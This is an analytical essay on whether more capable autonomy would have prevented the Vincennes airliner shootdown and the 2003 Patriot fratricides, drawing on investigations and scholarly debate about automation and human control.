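# Would more capable autonomy have prevented the Vincennes shootdown and the Patriot fratricides?

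## The three shootdowns and the systems involved

Air defense systems detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles that threaten a ship, a base or a population. At least 89 militaries use them, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), and computers have done much of this work for decades. In 1988, a crew operating the US Navy's Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating the US Army's Patriot system shot down two coalition jets. None of the three aircraft posed a threat to the crews. Writers on autonomous weapons draw opposite lessons from these cases. Some argue that people under stress made errors that a more capable machine could have avoided. Others answer that in 2003 the systems for classifying and identifying aircraft were at fault, and that the crews had learned to trust them.

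### The shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz. The Airbus A300 was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, about eight nautical miles from the ship, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). All of the roughly 290 people on board died.

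In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A that was descending toward its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. The battery's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the time as 2348 GMT on 22 March, so both dates appear in accounts of the shootdown.

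On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet on a bombing run near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, killing the pilot. *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* (CBS News, April 2003) identified him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The military later found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

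### From radar return to launch

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and picks up their echoes. Each echo gives an object's direction and distance. A computer links successive echoes from one object into a numbered track, a running record of the object's position, speed and height. The Vincennes's radar first detected Flight 655 at a range of 47 nautical miles and a height of 900 feet, and seconds later the airliner was track number 4131.

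A person or a machine must then work out what the track is. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) described this as a series of narrowing questions. On land, an observer asks whether a warm blob is a rock or a vehicle, then whether the vehicle is a tank, then whose tank it is. In the air, the observer asks whether the track is an aircraft or a missile, then whether an aircraft is a fighter or an airliner, then whether it is a friend or an enemy. Classification means deciding what kind of object a track represents, and identification means deciding whose it is or whether it is civilian.

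Identifying an aircraft's type may not establish which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq and its opponent France flew the same French-made aircraft. A ballistic missile falling toward a defended area, however, hardly needs a further check on who owns it, so once a system has classified a track as a ballistic missile, the question of whose it is is largely settled.

The decision to fire comes next. A hostile identification does not always lead to firing, because the target may be out of range or less urgent than another. The launch comes last. Modern weapons nearly always go where their users aim them, so the Office of Technology Assessment attributed most attacks on friendly forces to mistaken but deliberate decisions earlier in the chain. It also pointed out that correct information at any step could prevent such an attack.

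On the Vincennes, seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, and the captain knew of a possible threat for only about the last four minutes. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

### Aegis

Aegis went to sea in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy laboratory that helps develop the system, describes its main parts. The SPY-1 radar can follow many objects at once. A set of computers named Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into one track file. Operators select a weapon, and the Weapon Control System calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet its target.

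The Vincennes in 1988 relied on people for the steps between the track file and the choice of weapon. They worked in the combat information center, the room from which a warship's officers direct the fighting. An identification supervisor queried tracks by radio and announced what he took them to be. He could do this from a separate console, where he manually set the distance at which the equipment detected replies. A tactical information coordinator reported range, speed and height over an internal voice circuit. An air-warfare officer sitting beside the captain combined these reports and advised him.

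The captain and his senior officers also had four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed every track as a symbol on a map with a line for its velocity. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so an operator had to read it from a small numerical readout on his own console.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The decision to fire was also human. The captain turned a firing key at 06:54:05 GMT, the missiles left their launcher 17 seconds later, and they reached the airliner 21 seconds after that.

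Ship combat systems can do more than this without a person. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for combat system manuals, provides for manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. It also covers "doctrine", the instructions a crew enters beforehand to select how the system will react to a given threat.

### Patriot

The basic Patriot unit is the battery, which has one radar, a truck-mounted engagement control station and eight launchers, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual. The radar searches a sector of sky. The computer in the control station processes the tracks, and each target is labeled unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a target is labeled hostile, the computer can send a launch command to a chosen launcher. It then steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over part of the tracking and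 relays what it detects to the ground.

Several batteries report to a battalion center, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles. The center has the data links to higher headquarters and the other services, so a battery normally learns through the battalion what an Air Force radar plane has detected.

Patriot can engage aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, but in 2003 it was there to stop tactical ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The deployment was large, with up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four coalition countries.

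The largest difference from the Vincennes is that Patriot classifies objects in software. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the system since the late 1970s, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the operators then add outside information, context and the rules in force, which the machine lacks. The operators may also abort a missile in flight.

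| Step | Aegis on the Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Software | Software |
| Classify | People, using height, speed, radio emissions and transponder replies | Software, using flight profile and other criteria |
| Identify | People, who give the track an identity | Software or people, depending on a setting |
| Decide to fire | The captain | An operator in semi-automatic mode; software in automatic mode, unless an operator stops it |
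| Launch and guide | Software, after the captain turns a key | Software, though an operator can abort |

### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. So if the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, Patriot fires only in automatic mode. A separate setting determines whether the system identifies targets automatically or leaves that to the crew.

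One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed when Patriot had to intercept ballistic missiles, a process too quick and complicated for a person to take part in each step. Crews first used the mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" by 2003.

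Hawley calls the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none" because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement, short of halting it. A launcher on standby cannot fire, even when the battery is in automatic mode. If someone orders the launcher to "ready" while the battery is in that mode, the system will engage any track that already qualifies as a target.

### How IFF works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio question-and-answer system. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a question, and a transponder in the target aircraft sends back a coded reply. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the operator can match a reply to a particular track. The transponder can reply in all directions.

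*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, explains the signals. In the older modes the question consists of two pulses, and the gap between them identifies the mode: 3 microseconds for Mode I, 5 for Mode II and 8 for Mode III. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² or 4,096 codes, written as four digits from 0 to 7. Mode II is for military use only. Flight 655 was sending 6760 in Mode III, which the military shares with civil air traffic control.

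These three modes are unencrypted, so an enemy can copy them. Mode 4 interrogations carry up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, and a transponder ignores any interrogation that fails the check. A valid Mode 4 reply is strong evidence of a friend. Its replacement, Mode 5, is more secure but still needs an interrogator at one end and a transponder at the other, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

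A missing reply is much harder to interpret. An enemy aircraft will not reply, but neither will a neutral aircraft without the right equipment or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. Jamming can also block a reply. Pilots sometimes switch their transponders off, and several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, fearing that the replies would give them away. For these reasons, the study described question-and-answer systems as friend identifiers, which sort aircraft into friends and unknowns.

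In the Persian Gulf in 1988, American intelligence had linked one Mode II code, 1100, to Iranian F-14s, so a crew that received it had some positive evidence that the aircraft was hostile. That inference depended on Iranian habits, which could change. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) notes that Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit in both Mode II and Mode III, so a civil reply was also weak evidence that an aircraft was civilian.

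### Identification without a reply

Non-cooperative methods are meant to identify an aircraft that does not answer. The simplest is to listen for its radar and radio transmissions, which have characteristic frequencies and patterns. This can identify a fighter by its radar, but only if the pilot has switched the radar on. Another method is to track an aircraft from takeoff, since one that leaves an enemy airfield is probably an enemy. This fails if the radar loses the aircraft behind a mountain or cannot separate two aircraft that fly close together. It is also less useful when airliners use the same runway.

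Radar echoes can also help identify an aircraft by its engines. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the returning signal, in a way that depends on the engine. But different aircraft can use the same engine, and *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives the example of the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport. The method also works only when the engine is at a suitable angle to the radar.

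An aircraft's shape is harder to determine. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is some 300 meters long, several times the length of an airliner, so the aircraft appears as a blob. A pulse of a few billionths of a second could pick out separate parts of the airframe. The computer would then need a catalog of how every relevant aircraft appears on radar from every angle, and some types look alike from the front. Radars with such short pulses were still in development in 1993.

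According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot's software recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile (speed, altitude and angle of flight) and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. A missing reply therefore counted toward classing a track as an enemy missile, even though it cannot show that an aircraft is hostile.

### Rules of engagement

Because the evidence is often incomplete, commanders use rules of engagement to set out in advance how their forces should treat doubtful cases. The central choice is whether to presume an unknown target friendly until shown to be hostile, or the reverse. *Avoiding Fratricide* says the choice depends on the consequences of each error. An aircraft carrier is a single, extremely valuable target, so in wartime the Navy presumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove otherwise. Fighters defending a wide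 area in several layers could presume the opposite, because an intruder that got past one layer would meet the next.

The United States and Iran were not formally at war in 1988, and the American rules for using force in the Gulf depended on "hostile intent". Washington had revised the rules after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, stressing that captains did not have to wait to be shot at first. A public notice warned pilots to be ready to identify themselves by radio to American warships. The regional command's directives also required every track that originated in Iran to be labeled "unknown assumed enemy", so a flight from Bandar Abbas carried that label from the start.

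Patriot's rules differed by type of target. In joint operations the Air Force usually set them, and in the early 1990s it wanted positive identification of an aircraft as hostile before a battery could fire, which the battery could get only from higher headquarters. During the 1991 war Patriot units were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft at all. Anti-radiation missiles came under self-defense, and in 2003 the rules allowed a battery to fire at one on its own authority. The rule that applied to a track therefore depended on how the software had classified it.

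## The case that machines would have done better

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner it had taken for a fighter, people first suspected the ship's elaborate radar and computer system. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* then reported that, according to leaks from the Navy's inquiry, sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and given the captain faulty information. Some roboticists and military lawyers have since argued from that finding that if stress makes people misread good data, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person might one day make fewer fatal mistakes.

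### Arkin's reasons

The best-known version of the argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which he based mainly on his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin predicted that robots would eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly.

Four of Arkin's reasons bear directly on air defense. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice it. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can combine more information from more sources before it fires, and do so far faster than a person could. It also need not be prone to scenario fulfillment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect and neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin gave the Vincennes as an example,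 citing the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that scenario fulfillment had contributed to the shootdown.

Arkin's point about self-preservation fits these cases less well than the other points do. He had in mind an unmanned vehicle that a commander can sacrifice. The Vincennes carried a crew, and a Patriot battery has soldiers in its control station and defends troops or a city. A machine controlling either system would have no fear for itself, but it would still have to protect those people, and waiting too long to fire on a real attacker could kill them.

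Most of the evidence in the article also concerns misconduct rather than misidentified targets. Arkin relied heavily on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating noncombatants or their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. A machine without anger would presumably not mistreat civilians, but the lack of anger would not necessarily help it tell an Airbus from an F-14 on radar. Arkin acknowledged this gap by including among the "daunting problems remaining" the need to develop perceptual algorithms with superior target discrimination, especially between combatants and noncombatants.

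Arkin kept the argument in his later writing but added conditions. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he repeated the point about the Vincennes and said better-than-human performance was attainable, "but not soon and not easily". In an essay for a computing magazine, Arkin (2015) named the ship again but supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers could establish whether they would save civilians. He also wanted designers to include a way for people to override them. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) dropped scenario fulfillment and the Vincennes from his list of reasons but kept self-preservation, emotion and the faster use of data. He also accepted that governments should ban the weapons if the weapons could not reduce harm to civilians.

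None of these four texts discusses the 2003 shootdowns. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* mentions Patriot only as an example of an existing autonomous weapon.

### The fallible human in the loop

Other writers use the shootdowns to make the more modest argument that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack, does not rule out mistakes.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt used the Vincennes to make this case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.) He wrote that the ship's computers accurately indicated that the airliner was climbing, yet the crew believed it was descending to attack. He also cited a 1994 incident in which two American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two US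 Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

Schmitt concluded that a man in the loop "is not a panacea", but he did not say that a machine in charge of the Vincennes would have spared the airliner. The altitude reading alone could not support that claim, because fighters also climb.

Larry Lewis extended the argument to one of the Patriot shootdowns in a 2018 paper for CNA, a research organization that analyzes military operations. He was addressing diplomats at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, many of whom saw human approval of each attack as the main safeguard. Lewis replied that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and fratricide for 19 of 109 American casualties in the major combat of 2003 in Iraq. In one Afghan case, soldiers who had come under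 attack every day for a week opened fire on girls who were cutting grass with sickles on a ridge. To the soldiers, the girls had appeared to be digging, with what looked like a slung weapon.

Lewis's Patriot example is the F/A-18. The software misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, and an operator then ordered the launchers to readiness without examining the track. Lewis presents this as a failure of human judgment, though he acknowledges problems in how people and automatic systems work together. But because the software erred first, the case shows only that a person can fail to catch a machine's error, not that the machine would have done better without the person.

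Lewis doesn't claim that it would have. Most of his remedies lie well before the moment of firing:

- Planners could have reconsidered placing Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap, where the jet was passing.
- They could have set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.
- The crew of the airborne radar plane could have worked harder to maintain a shared picture of the airspace.
- Army training and doctrine could have put more weight on following air contacts and comparing outside information with the battery's own radar.
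- The Patriot crews could have told higher headquarters, which may have known more, what they were about to engage.

Lewis found support for this approach in Afghanistan. From 2009, commanders there put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation, so that troops had fewer judgments to make during it. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. Lewis also describes a study of drones in Afghanistan, which had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft despite their excellent cameras and precise weapons. This suggests that better equipment is not enough by itself. Lewis attributes the drones' higher rate to a complicated command structure and poor exchange of information.

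Lewis recommends that states measure how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target and compare that rate with other weapons' rate. He suggests that if autonomous weapons hit the wrong target less often, the law might even require states to use them as a feasible precaution.

### Cummings's certification test

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew F/A-18s for the Navy, made this kind of comparison a condition for using autonomous weapons. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners for a ban prefer, is too vague to help. A pilot who releases a bomb while dodging missiles has control in some sense, but people reason badly in those conditions. She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead.

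Cummings proposed certification at two levels. A senior person would certify that a target was legitimate and under what conditions. Rigorous testing would also have to show that the weapon was significantly better than humans, in similar circumstances, at identifying the target correctly, responding to unexpected events and following the rules of engagement. She thought militaries would be obliged to use a weapon that passed this test.

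Her two main cases show where she expected machines to pass. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The target was a building on a map, and Cummings considered existing missiles more accurate than pilots at hitting buildings. Her other case is the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, in which 26 people died and one investigation counted 130 human errors. The target was moving, its identity was uncertain and time was short. Cummings judged that the autonomous systems of 2019 would do worse than people in such conditions. She cited an image classifier that mislabeled ordinary road vehicles, including a school bus, when they appeared in unusual poses. Engineers also did not know how to test such software for errors in situations new to it.

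All three cases belong in the same category as the Black Hawk shootdown. Her evidence applies only partly to them because it comes from cameras, while Aegis and Patriot rely mainly on radar and radio signals. Image recognition has also improved since 2019, so her standard holds up better than her verdict on the technology. Her article mentions Patriot only briefly, as an automated defense whose accuracy people have debated.

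### Defenders in 2025 and 2026

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends a similar comparison on openly consequentialist grounds. He argues that an autonomous weapon is permissible in a particular combat situation only if it can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would, and that the state that wants to use it must show this. He thinks machines may never meet this condition in close urban combat, but may well outperform people in the air and at sea in the near future.

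Heller's main argument is that people are hard to improve. Training cannot expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death, so nobody can be sure how they will behave when they face it. A machine can train on far more situations, and its training can be realistic without fear, noise or fatigue. His critics, Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Marta Bo, object that militaries build and test these systems on limited or artificial data, and that an accuracy rate from one sample may not hold in new circumstances. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't settle whether a soldier or a machine would cope better with an unusual case.

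Lewis, too, counts air defense among the easier settings, because crews there either rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them. He adds, citing the Patriot case, that a risk of fratricide remains. Yet the airliner over the Gulf and the two jets returning from missions were all shot down in this supposedly easy setting. An uncluttered sky does not help much if a fighter, an airliner and a missile can look similar on a screen.

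In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) places the important human judgment before activation, when trained staff decide where, for how long and against which targets a weapon may act. He observes that militaries have long accepted autonomy in defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, despite well-known incidents that killed friendly forces and civilians. He attributes this to the need for speed, since a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. This argument from necessity could hold even if the machine misidentified more aircraft than a careful person with plenty of time would.

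Deveraux also quotes the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who expect that shifting some battlefield command functions to AI "will help prevent friendly fire incidents". This is a general prediction about future systems, though it comes close to a claim about Patriot. No defender of autonomous weapons appears to have explicitly claimed in print that more autonomy would have prevented the 2003 shootdowns. Arkin and Schmitt write about the Vincennes, and Lewis uses the F/A-18 shootdown to show that human approval can fail.

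### The argument in four premises

To reach the conclusion that a machine would have avoided a particular shootdown, a defender needs four premises:

1. Human distortion, such as fear or scenario fulfillment, caused the deaths.
2. A machine would have been free of that distortion.
3. The machine would have had adequate data to identify the aircraft.
4. The machine would not have added errors of its own that were as serious.

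The first premise requires only that the aircraft would have survived if the crew had read the evidence calmly and correctly, so human distortion need not be the sole cause. Schmitt's point about the altitude gives this some support for the Vincennes. However, *Machine Failing* (2024) disputes the sharp division between human and technical error, tracing both the 1988 and the 2003 shootdowns partly to choices that procurement officials and contractors made when they developed the software. For 2003, the premise also faces the objection of Hawley, the Army psychologist, that the automation misclassified the aircraft and the Army had taught its crews to trust the automation.

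The second premise holds for fear and fatigue, since a computer does not panic, but a defender needs a separate argument for scenario fulfillment. Designers and commanders can still give a machine a fixed expectation, as with Patriot's rule about missing IFF replies and the Gulf order to treat tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. A machine following either rule would have started with the same bias toward classifying tracks as hostile as a nervous crew, even on calm days. Heller accepts that machines have biases and says only that they differ from human ones.

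Arkin left the third premise to future research. Schmitt was more confident, writing that modern sensors can assess an object's shape, size, speed, material and type of propulsion. Arkin's point about combining sources is strong for the F/A-18, because an airborne radar plane had reported the jet as friendly and the Patriot system had not matched that report to its own track. A machine that combined the two could have identified the jet as friendly. But this depends on the information being available, and faster processing cannot supply a transponder reply that never arrived.

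As for the fourth, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that military AI may introduce new types of mistake even as it reduces human error, and takes the Patriot shootdowns as its example. Such mistakes may also spread further than a frightened crew's error, because a flaw in shared software is present in every battery that runs it. Lewis draws an analogy with self-driving cars, which an early study found were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, although they were at fault in none of the crashes. They obeyed the rules but failed to anticipate other drivers. An air defense system could likewise apply its criteria correctly and shoot down a friendly pilot whose transponder had failed.

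The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to look only at the reliability of the system itself. If he is right, the fourth premise concerns the weapon together with the people who choose when and where to use it. The premise would then cover Lewis's planners and corridors, which would make it easier to satisfy, and some of the credit for a good result would belong to those people.

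### Three meanings of "more autonomy"

Arkin defines autonomy as the ability to designate and engage a target without further human intervention once someone has given the machine its task. He recognizes that Patriot in automatic mode meets this definition. Lewis and Cummings call Patriot automated rather than autonomous, because it follows set rules and does not reason under uncertainty. Someone defending autonomy could adopt their definition and argue that the 2003 fratricides are evidence only against crude, rule-bound software. That argument is reasonable, but it changes the proposal to one for better software, whether or not a person keeps the decision to fire.

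"More autonomy" can therefore mean three different changes:

| Change | Classification and identification | Decision to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Same software firing alone | As before | Software |
| Better software advising a human | Improved | A person |
| Better software firing alone | Improved | Software |

Letting the same software fire on its own would not have helped the Tornado's crew. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries were already in automatic mode at the time of that shootdown. Once the software has misclassified a friendly jet as a missile, the operator's override is the last chance to save it, and full autonomy would remove that override. The later loss of the F/A-18 weakens the case for human control, because the Army had by then introduced measures to put people firmly in control. On the Vincennes, the crew did the identifying, so someone would have had to specify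 in advance which tracks Aegis should attack.

Engineers are working on a more modest proposal, which is better software to advise a human. Burns (2021) describes a Naval Postgraduate School project that matched AI methods to the separate steps of a ship's defense, from identifying unknown contacts to selecting a weapon. Arkin himself welcomed "ethical advisory systems" for soldiers in his 2015 essay. Lewis also sees a use for AI in target identification but warns that people may trust its output too readily.

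Arkin and Heller mainly have in mind better software that fires without human approval, which Cummings would allow after certification. Whether it would do better than software that only advises depends largely on whether a person would have overruled correct advice or taken too long to accept it. The Vincennes gives some reason to worry about this, since the crew believed the airliner was descending when correct altitude data available to them showed it climbing. Patriot's operators, by contrast, accepted a wrong classification. They would presumably have accepted a correct one too, and the jets would have survived without removing the operators. The 2003 cases therefore give good reason to improve classification but very little reason to take the decision away from people.

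### What "capable enough" has to mean

If "capable enough" means "able to avoid this error", it is true by definition that a capable enough machine would not have erred, and equally true of a capable enough crew. No fact about Aegis, Patriot or any later system could count against such a claim. Schwarz and Renic have something like this in mind when they complain, in a passage that Heller quotes, of comparisons with "an imagined system of perfect rationality".

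Heller can answer that he compares machines with actual soldiers in a specific situation. For a weapon that a state wants to buy, tests can in principle settle the comparison. For a past shootdown there is no weapon to test, so anyone who claims a machine would have done better has to describe one. They have to say what data the machine would have received, such as whether it had only the ship's own radar and transponder replies or also airline schedules and reports from other aircraft. They also have to say how reliably it could have told an airliner from a fighter, or a jet from a missile, from those data in the minutes available.

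A machine programmed to hold fire unless it had positive proof of hostility would probably have spared all three aircraft, and it would have needed no intelligence to do so. Switching the weapon off would also have spared them, but neither approach would have been much use against a real F-14 or a real missile. A specification therefore needs one error rate for shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft and another for letting attackers through.

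The comparison needs the same two figures for humans. Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress, and that there are extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither those studies nor those records measure how often a trained crew with a few minutes and a radar screen mistakes a harmless aircraft for an attacker, or the reverse.

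## The case that automation was part of the cause

John Hawley spent more than 35 years watching how soldiers work with Patriot's software. In his view, the Army automated the system, left its crews with a supervising job that people do badly, and then trained them too little to do it. On his account, the failure started with the automation and ended with the operators who let the 2003 launches go ahead.

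### A control logic made for nuclear war

Hawley thinks the logic behind Patriot's automatic mode suited Safeguard, the missile defense system it came from. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Safeguard had no airliners or friendly jets to avoid, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of error.

Before the Army fielded Patriot, some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The early studies Hawley took part in supported the opposite view, at least for defense against aircraft, because the software was too "brittle". By this he means it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, a friendly jet descending toward its base without an IFF reply may fit the criteria for a hostile missile. Someone who knows the base is there can think of another explanation, if they have the time and experience.

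The Army kept the automatic mode because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. The Army used it against Scuds in 1991 and was very pleased with Patriot afterward. Patriot's actual performance is disputed. By official figures, it destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put its success rate below 9 percent. Hawley also heard of several near-misses with friendly aircraft. He thinks the Army's satisfaction led to complacency, and then to a trust in the automatic mode that the evidence did not justify.

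### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project for the Army's air defense school at Fort Bliss, Texas, and reading the research on people and automation. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He made this argument in a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, and to the people who developed the system and its training, but without success. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience level.

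After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge at Fort Bliss asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory took on the question, and Hawley gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer from the investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

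That remark comes from Hawley's own account, and his laboratory published a version of the paper only in 2005, after the shootdowns. Hawley also writes that specialists can predict the kinds of error an automated system will cause, but are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be. So the warning is decent evidence that the Army could have foreseen the danger, but not of how often a crew would shoot down a friendly aircraft.

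The Army's own tests are stronger evidence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of these tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and better ways to recognize aircraft that do not reply to identification signals, but never fully fixed the problem. The Army did not cover it in operator training.

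The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but no one tested whether they could. The same operators worked in a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question, which seems incompatible with correcting its mistakes.

### What automation left for the operator

Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation", a term he defines using work by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Designers automate whatever they can, users adopt the result, and neither gives enough thought to how it affects human performance. Operators are left with whatever the machine cannot handle. Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. The change also happened gradually, as successive upgrades gave the computer more to do.

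People supervising a machine are poor at staying alert while nothing unusual happens, and a long run of correct results makes them less inclined to check the next one. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what is happening before they can step in, and a Patriot crew may have a minute or less. Their manual skills also fade. Simulators help only up to a point, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which someone most needs to intervene. Hawley therefore rejects the common belief that a more automated system needs less expertise from its operators.

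He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials thought they had met the requirement even when human control amounted to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

If he is right, Patriot in 2003 was already operating almost as if the software fired alone, whichever mode the crew had selected. Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on the mode. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode, while Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that the battery was in a mode that required approval and that an operator accepted the wrong classification and authorized the shot. A crew that had learned to trust the software would probably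 have allowed the launch in either mode.

Still, "de facto fully automated" probably does not describe every crew. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who was with Patriot batteries during the invasion. He or she described operators seeing false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real, so at least some operators did not believe everything on the screen.

### Giving control back to the crews

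The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the war in Iraq. Heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", supported by changes to the software, displays and training. In other unclassified passages, which Hawley quotes, it called for a move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

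The Board called Patriot's overall performance as a missile defense a substantial success, judging eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles in the air at the same time. Crews would then need to watch the software more closely while having less time to do it.

In an early attempt to apply the new thinking, the Army trained a unit in 2005 and 2006 to test new Patriot software together with a Fire Coordination Center, a command post that might take over the decision to fire. This post resembled the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, the kind of room where the Vincennes crew had made their mistakes. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that fratricides like those of 2003 were still far too common in the test. But the crews had been badly prepared, so the result cannot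 show whether the design or the training was to blame.

Tighter human control also created risks during the war. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get approval, so the rule effectively sidelined Patriot. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

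By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is not always right, had added checks on decisions to fire, and was teaching trainees to question the software's classifications. Hawley still thought the training was too short and complained that operators moved to other jobs before they became really good at this one. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when tests departed from the script.

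### The same role in other air defenses

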